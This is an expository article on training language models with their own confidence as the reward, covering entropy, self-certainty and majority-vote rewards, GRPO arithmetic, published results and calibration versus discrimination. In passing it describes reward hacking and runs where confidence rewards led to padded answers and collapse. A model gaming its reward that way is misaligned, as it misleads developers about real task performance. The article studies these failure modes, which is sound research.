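# When a language model's confidence can serve as its reward: the conditions under which confidence tracks correctness

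## Training a language model on its own confidence

Developers usually build a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then adjust it in post-training so that its answers are more useful or more often right. For mathematics and programming, they do much of this adjustment by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and an update makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores normally come from an answer key or a set of tests. In 2025 several research groups trained models on problems without using solutions, by replacing the answer key or tests with a measure of the model's own confidence, such as how strongly it favours the words it writes or how often its separate attempts end in the same answer.

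Training a language model on its own confidence raised accuracy in many experiments, sometimes about as much as training with the answer key. In others, accuracy rose for a while and then fell steeply. The outcome depends largely on whether the model's confident answers tend to be its correct ones, since a model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. That tendency varies with the problems, the model and the stage of training.

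### How a reward changes a model

In this setting, a policy is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. The model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same prompt can differ. A rollout is one such attempt during training.

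In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives each response a gold reward of 1 if the final answer matches a trusted reference answer or passes the tests, and 0 otherwise. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) states the standard objective, which is to maximize the average reward over prompts and responses.

DeepSeek used this method for the model it presented in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each training step, it sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems. The model had to put its answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a simple rule could check it. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases checked the code. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek decided against using a second neural network to score reasoning problems because it had found such networks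 prone to reward hacking in long runs, meaning that the reward rises while performance on the real task falls. Checking answers with a fixed rule against a trusted answer leaves much less room for reward hacking, but a confidence reward lacks this protection.

The arithmetic of one update is simple. Suppose the model attempts a problem 16 times. Five rollouts reach the correct answer, 15; seven reach 12; the other four scatter. The average gold reward is 5/16, or 0.31. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus that average, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.69 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.31. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, turns these numbers into a change of parameters. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write it as

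$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $A(y)$ is the advantage, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of parameter change that makes response $y$ more probable. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way. The reward enters the formula only through $A(y)$, and it does not have to measure correctness.

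Most work on confidence rewards uses a descendant of REINFORCE or something close to it, often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The dominant method before it, PPO, trained a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average over the group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt. In the version that DeepSeek used for R1, training maximises

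$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of rollout $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability when the model produced it. Clipping removes the gain from pushing that ratio far beyond 1 in a single round. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the advantages, which become 1.48 and −0.67 in the example. If all 16 rollouts have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups that contain both correct and incorrect rollouts.

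The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The penalty compares the policy with a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this training, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is meant to limit over-optimization of an imperfect reward. Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1 and also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift more than it limited the total distance. *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the penalty to encourage exploration. The penalty does not depend on which answers are correct, so it restrains both useful and harmful changes.

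### Why researchers want a reward without labels

A gold reward requires that someone already has the answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) notes that mathematics needs experts to work out solutions, and code needs comprehensive test suites and environments to run them in. These requirements limit gold rewards to carefully prepared domains. New and specialised fields may have plenty of questions but no reliable labels, which is the problem that motivates *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

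In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) expect reliable reference answers to become increasingly hard to obtain at any price as models reach or pass expert ability in a field, because fewer people can supply or check them. Further progress also requires harder problems, whose answers cost the most.

When there is no answer key, a model can sometimes be rewarded for passing a check instead of for its confidence. He et al. point out that checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it: a proof assistant such as Lean can verify in seconds a proof that took a mathematician weeks, and numerical evaluation can test a proposed integral. Such a check is a safer reward than confidence because it does not become less reliable as the model changes. The case for confidence rewards is strongest for questions that have a definite answer but no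 label and no easy check.

### From entropy minimization to language models

Training models on their own confidence predates modern language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They trained each classifier to fit the labels and to have low entropy on the unlabelled examples, with a weight $\lambda$ on the entropy term. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so low entropy means a confident prediction. They stated that unlabelled data help only under some assumption about how inputs relate to classes. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so that a good boundary between them runs through regions with few examples.

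They tested this on artificial data with two classes. Averaged over 75 set-ups, a classifier that ignored the unlabelled examples had an error rate of 14.9%, compared with 14.1% for one with the entropy term and 10.4% for one trained with every label. The entropy term's small gain was largest where the classes overlapped least. In another experiment, the clusters in the data had nothing to do with the labels. The entropy term did almost no harm there, because a few labels were enough for cross-validation, which tests each setting on labelled examples set aside from training, to choose a $\lambda$ close to zero and so switch off the misleading confidence signal.

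Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, brought a simpler version to neural networks. For each unlabelled image, the network takes the class to which it currently gives the highest probability as a "pseudo-label" and trains on it as if it were the true class. Lee argued that this amounts to minimizing entropy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, pseudo-labels reduced the network's error from 21.89% to 16.15% with only 100 labelled images, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000. Lee increased the weight of the pseudo-labels gradually, because too much weight early in training disturbed learning even from the labelled images. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) treats his paper as the first use of the technique in deep learning for vision and the basis for most later work.

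For language models, the natural pseudo-label is the majority answer, meaning the most frequent final answer among several sampled responses, even if fewer than half of them give it. Shafayat and colleagues recount that researchers had already fine-tuned models on such answers in 2023 and 2024, typically for one round or a few. In 2025, researchers moved the signal inside the reinforcement-learning loop, where the model generates new responses and new rewards at every update.

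Several groups began training language models on their own confidence within a few weeks of each other. In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to each rollout that agreed with the majority answer, and trained on the unlabelled test problems. Shafayat and colleagues used the same majority-vote reward on ordinary training sets. According to *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025), Agarwal and colleagues were the first to study entropy minimization in the post-training of language models. Prabhudesai and colleagues used low entropy as the sole reward in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025). Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty, a related score that is high when the model's next-token probabilities are far from uniform.

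Zhao and colleagues replaced the gold reward in GRPO with the confidence score and kept the rest of the algorithm, including the KL penalty. On a single problem, replacing the gold reward can train the model against the correct answer. In the earlier example, the majority answer is 12, which is wrong. Before rescaling, a majority-vote reward gives the seven rollouts that reached 12 an advantage of 0.56 and lowers the advantage of the five correct rollouts from 0.69 to −0.44.

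Even so, average results on mathematics came close to those with gold rewards. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset with each kind of reward, and obtained these accuracies:

| Reward in training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
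| Gold | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Shafayat and colleagues also found that, on two of their three training sets, a model trained with the majority-vote reward did as well as one rewarded for correct answers. On DAPO, the hardest set, it reached 75% of the other model's final performance before its accuracy began to fall.

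Some of these gains probably have little to do with better reasoning. Prabhudesai and colleagues note that certain base models score near zero before training because they follow instructions poorly, which inflates the improvement. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K with self-certainty as the reward, and part of what it learned was to stop producing gibberish. The 3B model is better evidence of improved reasoning because it could already solve two thirds of those problems before training.

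Grandvalet and Bengio, and later Lee, included some labels in the training objective alongside the confidence term. The 2025 methods use no labels, so the reward cannot show when confidence has become misleading. These methods therefore depend on confidence tracking correctness throughout training.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning behind these methods is seldom set out in full. It needs four premises.

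1. On the training problems, more confident answers are more often correct. Zhao and colleagues rely on the observation that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks, Shafayat and colleagues on the observation that answers on which rollouts agree are more often right. Both are tendencies with exceptions, and a narrow vote among scattered answers is weak evidence; the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore rewards an answer only when consensus is strong. The premise is false for a set of problems if a comparison with the answer key shows that confident answers there are right no more often than hesitant ones.

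2. Training raises the probability of the answers it rewards. This is what the policy-gradient formula is designed to do, and He and colleagues argue that under the majority-vote reward each update shifts probability toward the majority answer. A run that left the rewarded answers no more probable than before would falsify it.

3. The correlation survives as the policy changes. The reward comes from the same model that training alters, so high confidence after 500 updates need not mean what it meant at the start. Shafayat and colleagues expect a useful signal only as long as the majority vote remains better than the model's single answers at each iteration. The premise fails if the confidence reward keeps rising while the share of rewarded answers that are correct falls, as happened in their long runs, some of which ended in collapse.

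4. What the model learns on one problem does not damage its answers to others. All problems share the same parameters, and one update adds up the gradients from a whole batch of them. The premise is false if updates on some problems lower accuracy on the rest, for instance because many wrong pseudo-labels push the parameters in the same direction.

If all four conditions hold, accuracy rises. With the first two, a single update improves accuracy. The third extends the improvement over hundreds or thousands of updates, and the fourth lets gains on separate problems add up to a better model.

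Premise 2 is the least disputed. The other premises matter because of it, since an effective training algorithm reinforces wrong answers as readily as right ones when the reward favours them. Premise 1 is ambiguous because "more confident" can compare answers to the same problem or answers to different problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it acts mainly on differences between answers to the same problem.

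The four premises are together sufficient, but accuracy can rise even when not all of them hold. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that most of the change in a model's output on any one problem comes from the other problems in the batch. A model may therefore improve on a problem whose own pseudo-label is wrong, as long as the errors on other problems do not reinforce one another. He et al. saw a similar effect in a very small experiment. They trained a model separately on six problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and each time the model then solved two unseen problems it had previously failed. The share of wrong pseudo-labels alone therefore does not determine whether training will help.

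## The signals that stand in for confidence

Under the first premise, more confident answers are more often correct, but the premise doesn't specify how to measure confidence. The methods of 2025 used at least six formulas. Most summarize the probabilities the model assigns while writing one response, whereas majority voting counts how many responses reach the same answer. Two formulas can rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders. This matters a great deal under GRPO, because the update depends on which rollouts score higher than others in their group and by how much, relative to the spread of the group's scores.

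### Scores computed from one response

Let a response $y$ consist of tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. Before writing token $t$, the model assigns a probability $p_t(v)$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary $V$, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Certainty-based rewards summarize these distributions in different ways.

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai and colleagues reward low entropy, averaged over the response. They call the method RENT, and its reward is

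$$r_{\text{entropy}}(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

The reward is highest, at zero, when the model puts all its probability on a single token at every step. It is lowest when the model assigns equal probability to every token in the vocabulary.

Zhao and colleagues call their method Intuitor. It uses self-certainty, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the same probability, and the model's own distribution:

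$$r_{\text{self-certainty}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{T\,|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big).$$

Entropy also measures distance from the uniform distribution, since $-H(p_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, U) - \log|V|$, but self-certainty takes the arguments of the divergence in the opposite order. Entropy weights each token by its own probability, so it depends mainly on the few plausible continuations. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on the probabilities of the many thousands of tokens the model would almost never write, and it grows without bound as any token's probability approaches zero. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work had found it less biased towards long responses than entropy and similar measures.

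A method called RLSF uses the gap between the two most likely tokens. As He and colleagues give the formula, it covers only the tokens of the final answer $a$ and leaves out the reasoning before them:

$$r_{\text{gap}}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t \in a}\Big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\Big).$$

Here $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the highest and second-highest probabilities at step $t$, and $M$ is a normalizing constant. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared ways of choosing which tokens to score, and their results give some support for scoring only the answer. Confidence in the last few tokens correlated most strongly with accuracy, while confidence in the early tokens correlated little.

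Entropy, self-certainty and the top-two gap depend only on the shape of each distribution. They ignore which token the model then drew from it. The remaining certainty-based rewards use the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. The average log-probability of a response is

$$r_{\text{log}}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t),$$

and its raw probability is

$$r_{\text{prob}}(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y_t) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

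RLSC uses the raw probability as its reward and EM-RL uses the log-probability, according to He and colleagues. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes EM-RL as reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. EM-RL also has a version that uses token-level entropy, as RENT does. The log-probability counts as an entropy reward because the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all the responses a model might write is the entropy of its distribution over whole responses. Summing the token entropies along each response, without dividing by length, gives the same average. The two scores can still differ for a particular response, which matters because GRPO compares individual responses within a group.

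Suppose two rollouts differ only in their last token, which is the answer. One gives the model's most probable answer, with probability 0.80, and the other gives the second most probable, with probability 0.18. The model's next-token distribution was the same at every step, so entropy, self-certainty and the top-two gap give both rollouts the same score, while log-probability and raw probability score the first higher. An entropy reward therefore cannot directly favour the likelier of two answers that follow the same reasoning. It favours lines of reasoning along which the model's next-token distributions are concentrated. Zhao and colleagues similarly expect rewarding self-certainty to change how the model reasons as well as which output is most likely.

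### A worked example

The table gives confidence scores for two responses, A and B, that a model with a four-token vocabulary writes to the same problem. Both reach the same final answer, and the model always writes the most likely token. Response A has two tokens, and at each step the model's probabilities, from highest to lowest, are 0.70, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001. Response B has four tokens, with probabilities of 0.80, 0.18, 0.01 and 0.01 at each step. The last column scores response A again after the model adds four tokens that restate the answer. These tokens are easy to predict, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.008, 0.001 and 0.001 at each step. All logarithms are natural, and a higher score means more confidence.

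| Score | A | B | Preferred, A or B | A with the answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 2.46 | 1.40 | A | 3.00 |
| Negative entropy | −0.62 | −0.58 | B | −0.25 |
| Average log-probability | −0.36 | −0.22 | B | −0.13 |
| Raw probability | 0.49 | 0.41 | A | 0.47 |

A ranks higher on self-certainty because the model almost rules out two of the four tokens, although it divides the remaining probability between the other two. B ranks higher on entropy because its leading token is further ahead, and on average log-probability because the tokens written had a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.70. A scores higher on raw probability only because it is shorter, so its score is the product of two numbers below one, while B's is the product of four.

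If B's last token had been the second choice, with probability 0.18, B's average log-probability would have fallen to −0.60, well below A's, but its entropy and self-certainty would not have changed.

Restating the answer raises all three averages. A moves from below B to above B on entropy and average log-probability, although the model has done no further reasoning and the answer is the same. Any text that is more predictable than the rest of the response, such as a repeated sentence or a copied question, also raises the averages, and some training runs ended in this kind of padding. Dividing by length stops a score from growing just because it has more terms, but it also lets easy tokens reduce the weight of the hard ones.

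The raw probability has the opposite bias, since each additional token lowers it or leaves it unchanged. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 400 tokens is about 38,000 times as probable as one of 500. In a GRPO group, a single short response could receive almost all of the positive advantage. The total log-probability ranks responses in the same order but compresses the differences between them.

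A change in response length during training is therefore hard to interpret on its own. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty as the reward, its responses became considerably longer than with gold rewards, whereas a majority-vote reward hardly lengthened them. They interpret the extra length as more detailed reasoning, and the improvement on programming problems is consistent with this. But self-certainty can also rise with length alone, so longer responses and higher confidence are weak evidence of better reasoning unless accuracy on separate problems rises too.

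### Majority vote and the need for comparable answers

Majority voting ignores token probabilities altogether. Let $a_i$ be the final answer of rollout $i$ in a group of $N$. The reward is

$$r_{\text{vote}}(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem to find the pseudo-label $\hat{a}$ and then trained on 32 of them. Shafayat and colleagues call their version SRT.

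In the worked example, voting gives A, B and the padded version of A the same reward, because all three have the same answer. Restating the answer or shortening the reasoning raises this reward only if it also leads the model to the majority answer more often. Voting stops changing the model once all the rollouts agree, since every advantage is then zero. A certainty-based reward keeps changing it, because rollouts with the same answer still differ slightly in their token probabilities, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of normal size.

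Voting requires a program to extract a final answer from each response and decide which answers match, for instance whether 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same. He and colleagues note that mathematics suits voting because its answers have clear formats, while many general tasks have no suitable rule for comparing answers. Prabhudesai and colleagues say that voting cannot handle long free-response questions. Sixteen good essays on one question would each get one vote because their wording would differ. In the pseudo-code for TTRL, such a tie goes to the answer that the program counted first, so the reward would be arbitrary.

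Code has a similar difficulty. Two correct programs can use different variable names or algorithms and share almost no lines. Comparing what the programs do instead of how they look requires suitable inputs and a safe environment to run them in, which is part of the setup researchers hoped to avoid by dropping gold rewards.

Voting can fail even when answers are easy to compare, if a problem has several correct ones. A problem that asks for any whole number satisfying some condition may have dozens of solutions. Voting gives a reward of 1 to the most frequent solution and 0 to every other valid one, so training teaches the model to avoid correct answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses such problems, where a method has to estimate which answers are correct while keeping their variety.

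One way around exact comparison is to group responses by meaning. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, minimize what they call semantic entropy, the uncertainty that remains when differently worded responses with the same meaning count as one. He and colleagues write the reward as

$$r_{\text{meaning}}(y) = \frac{|C(y)|}{G},$$

where $C(y)$ is the cluster of responses that mean the same as $y$ and $G$ is the size of the group. In a group of 16, a response in a cluster of seven has a reward of 0.44 and a response in a cluster of five has 0.31, so a minority view loses less than under a strict vote. Another method, Co-Reward, keeps the strict vote but takes a second one on a reworded version of the question and adds the two rewards. Clustering still depends on some procedure for deciding when two responses mean the same, and for a long essay or program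 that decision may be as hard as judging quality.

Certainty-based rewards avoid the comparison, so researchers can apply them to any text. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with self-certainty on 3,200 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, without running any tests. The model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose to 15.3%, the same as after self-certainty training on mathematics alone. On CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of a short program, accuracy rose from 23.6% to 41.1%, compared with 41.6% after training on mathematics. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a general change in how the model responds rather than from practice at programming. In responses to ten LiveCodeBench problems sampled during training on code, Zhao and colleagues found that the model first learned to produce valid Python and later began to reason in ordinary language before writing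 code.

### The first results

The first papers presented their results as evidence that a model can improve its reasoning without labels. Later work tested that claim on more models and in longer runs, and raised doubts about some of the gains on Qwen models. In the early experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a separate training set, while Zuo and colleagues trained on the unlabelled benchmark questions themselves. Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained on the benchmark questions, except on GSM8K.

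Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B both scored two to four percentage points lower on GSM8K and MATH500 when trained with self-certainty as the reward than when trained with gold rewards. Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that self-certainty matches gold rewards on mathematics, but in the body of the paper they call the method slightly worse overall.

The models trained with self-certainty improved faster at the start. After ten updates of 128 problems each, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500, compared with 75.8% and 59.6% with gold rewards. It then slipped slightly on both, while the model trained with gold rewards kept improving and overtook it. The whole gain from self-certainty on these two benchmarks came within the first ten updates, which is easier to explain if the reward brings out an ability the model already has than if it teaches a new one.

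Self-certainty did better than gold rewards on tasks unlike the training problems. It scored 41.6% on CRUXEval-O, compared with 34.1% for gold rewards and 29.9% for majority voting, without a code-specific reward. Zhao and colleagues credit this to self-certainty scoring the whole response and not only the final answer. The low result for majority voting, which like gold rewards scores only the answer, is consistent with that explanation.

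Agarwal and colleagues report that Qwen-7B trained with EM-RL, which uses no labels, performed as well as or better than the same model trained on 60,000 labelled examples with GRPO or with RLOO, another descendant of REINFORCE. They also reduced entropy without any training, by adjusting the model's token scores while it wrote. With this adjustment, Qwen-32B equalled or exceeded GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. Since no parameters changed, the model must already have had the ability.

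The largest gains came from majority voting. In *TTRL*, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, separately on each benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC (easier American competition problems) and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama-3.1-8B improved on all four benchmarks, but gained less than Qwen on the three mathematics ones. Its accuracy rose from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH500, for example.

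To evaluate majority voting, Zuo and colleagues compared it with training on the correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 with rewards based on those answers, then tested it on the same problems, which gave it an advantage. The accuracy curve with majority voting still came close to this model's. Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others, so the model had learned more than a fixed set of answers.

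With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, the average accuracy of a single response at the end of training was more than 20 points above that of a vote among 16 responses at the start. A model that only learned to reproduce its initial votes could not have improved this much. The vote also became more accurate during training, so the pseudo-labels improved along with the model, as the third premise requires.

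Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether entropy rewards do more than teach a model to present its answers properly. As a control, they trained models with a reward that depended only on the format of the answer. They also compared RENT with their own version of majority voting, with Intuitor's published code and with rewards of 0 or 1 assigned at random. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model that developers had already trained to follow instructions, the accuracies were:

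| Reward in training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 31.1% |
| Format only | 91.3% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 15.6% | 33.8% |
| Random | 91.0% | 77.4% | 45.9% | 15.6% | 34.2% |
| Entropy (RENT) | 91.1% | 82.3% | 51.8% | 27.0% | 36.5% |
| Majority vote | 93.3% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 34.6% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9% | 78.3% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 33.7% |

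Format and random rewards produced almost the same accuracies, averaging 2.6 points above the untrained model. A fair estimate of a confidence reward's contribution is therefore its gain over these rewards rather than over the untrained model. Measured this way, the entropy reward added about 5 points on MATH500 and 6 on AMC, and nothing on GSM8K. It had the best average of the confidence rewards, but its lead depends on AIME, which has only 30 problems. Across the other four benchmarks, entropy averaged 65.4% and majority voting 65.6%. The gain over the format reward also varied between models. On GSM8K, entropy raised Mistral-7B from 38.1% to 49.2%, compared with 39.3% for the format reward, but Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with the format reward than with entropy.

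## Which correlation a reward needs

Suppose a model attempts two problems eight times each. Its confidence is 0.9 in every response to the first problem, and six of the eight are correct. Its confidence is 0.4 in every response to the second, and two are correct. Over all sixteen responses, the correlation between confidence and correctness is 0.5, so more confident answers are more often correct, as the first premise requires. But a model rewarded for its confidence would learn nothing from either problem, because all eight responses to a problem get the same reward and every advantage is therefore zero.

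The premise therefore has to concern differences between responses to the same problem. Let $r$ be the reward of a response and let $c$ be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and the covariance over a whole set of problems $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,c) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r,c \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\ \mathbb{E}[c \mid x]\big).$$

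The first part is the average covariance within a problem. The second is positive when the model is more accurate on the problems where it is more confident on average. In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 0.0625, so the entire correlation comes from the second.

This is true of REINFORCE as well as GRPO. A reward that is the same for every response to a problem contributes nothing to the expected update, because the probabilities of the responses sum to one and cannot all rise together. Subtracting a single average for the whole batch would give positive advantages to responses on the problem where the model is confident and negative ones to responses on the other problem, but these would only add noise to the update.

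*Position* (2026) describes a model that estimates, before it starts to answer a question, how likely it is to answer correctly. Even a perfect estimate could not serve as a reward for the answers, because it is the same for every answer to that question. *Position* proposes training the estimate itself by comparing it with the model's actual accuracy, which requires a source of correct answers.

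Correlation across problems can help researchers choose which problems to train on, but it doesn't show which of the model's responses to a given problem to prefer.

### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers most often judge a confidence score by its calibration. A score is calibrated if the fraction of correct answers at each confidence level equals that level, so 70% of answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group answers into bins by confidence and average the absolute difference between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

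Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A confidence score can have good calibration without a good AUROC, and vice versa. If a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5. Halving every confidence of a well-calibrated model makes it poorly calibrated but leaves its AUROC unchanged.

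In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured both properties on a Qwen2.5-7B model they had trained with gold rewards on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answer had an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of the scores they compared, but an ECE of 0.36. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so it assigns the words of that answer a probability near 1 by the time it writes them. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal state had a much better ECE of 0.10, but an AUROC of only 0.55.

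For a reward, discrimination matters more than calibration. GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, so adding 0.2 to every confidence, or halving every confidence, doesn't change the advantages. A model that is overconfident by a constant amount therefore trains the same way as a calibrated one. However, an AUROC computed over many questions at once has the same weakness as the pooled correlation, because a confidence score can get a high AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones.

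Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, where they took a majority vote over responses and weighted each vote by the model's confidence in that response. They illustrate it with a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. A confidence score that is always 0.95 on the easy questions and always 0.05 on the hard ones is perfectly calibrated for this model, but it cannot help to choose between two answers to the same question.

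They therefore introduced within-question discrimination. It takes every pair of a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, and gives the share of pairs in which the correct response has the higher confidence. They applied it to nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters, on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The last column below shows how many fewer responses a confidence-weighted vote needed than an ordinary vote of the same accuracy, when the weighted vote used ten responses per question. The calibration errors were measured after a standard rescaling of each score.

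| Confidence score | Calibration error | Within-question discrimination | Responses saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its response 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its response from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the response, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of the token "1" when rating 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The four scores ranked in the same order by savings as by how well they separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question. The best-calibrated score ranked last on both measures, and the worst-calibrated score ranked second.

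The third score is directly relevant to training because it ranks responses exactly as the average log-probability reward does. A figure of 59% is only slightly better than chance, and means that this reward would favour the wrong response in about two pairs out of five. Taubenfeld and colleagues also found, for the fourth score with one model on the MATH dataset, that the higher-scoring response was more likely to be correct when the difference in confidence was larger. If the same holds for scores used as rewards, the errors fall mostly on pairs with similar rewards, where they do the least damage.

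Some evidence for confidence rewards leaves it unclear which kind of correlation is present. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared correct and incorrect responses on MATH and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At each reasoning step, it measured the probability the model assigned to the response's final answer, relative to the other answers the model had given to that problem. In correct responses, the model began to favour the final answer earlier and did so more consistently. The comparison grouped responses by number of steps, not by problem, so part of the difference may arise because more of the correct responses come from easy problems. The accuracy of models trained on this signal is stronger evidence. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH when trained this way without labels, compared with 51.8% when the same group trained it with gold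 rewards and GRPO.

### The covariance condition

How much a reward improves accuracy on one problem can be worked out exactly for an idealized update. Let the update multiply the probability of each response by $e^{\eta r(y)}$ and then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$\pi_\eta(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,e^{\eta r(z)}}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of this tilt. At $\eta = 0$ the policy is unchanged, and as $\eta$ grows, probability moves towards responses with high rewards. He et al. analyse training with the same formula, because it gives the policy that maximizes average reward minus a KL penalty. In that case $\eta = 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, so a weaker penalty allows a stronger tilt.

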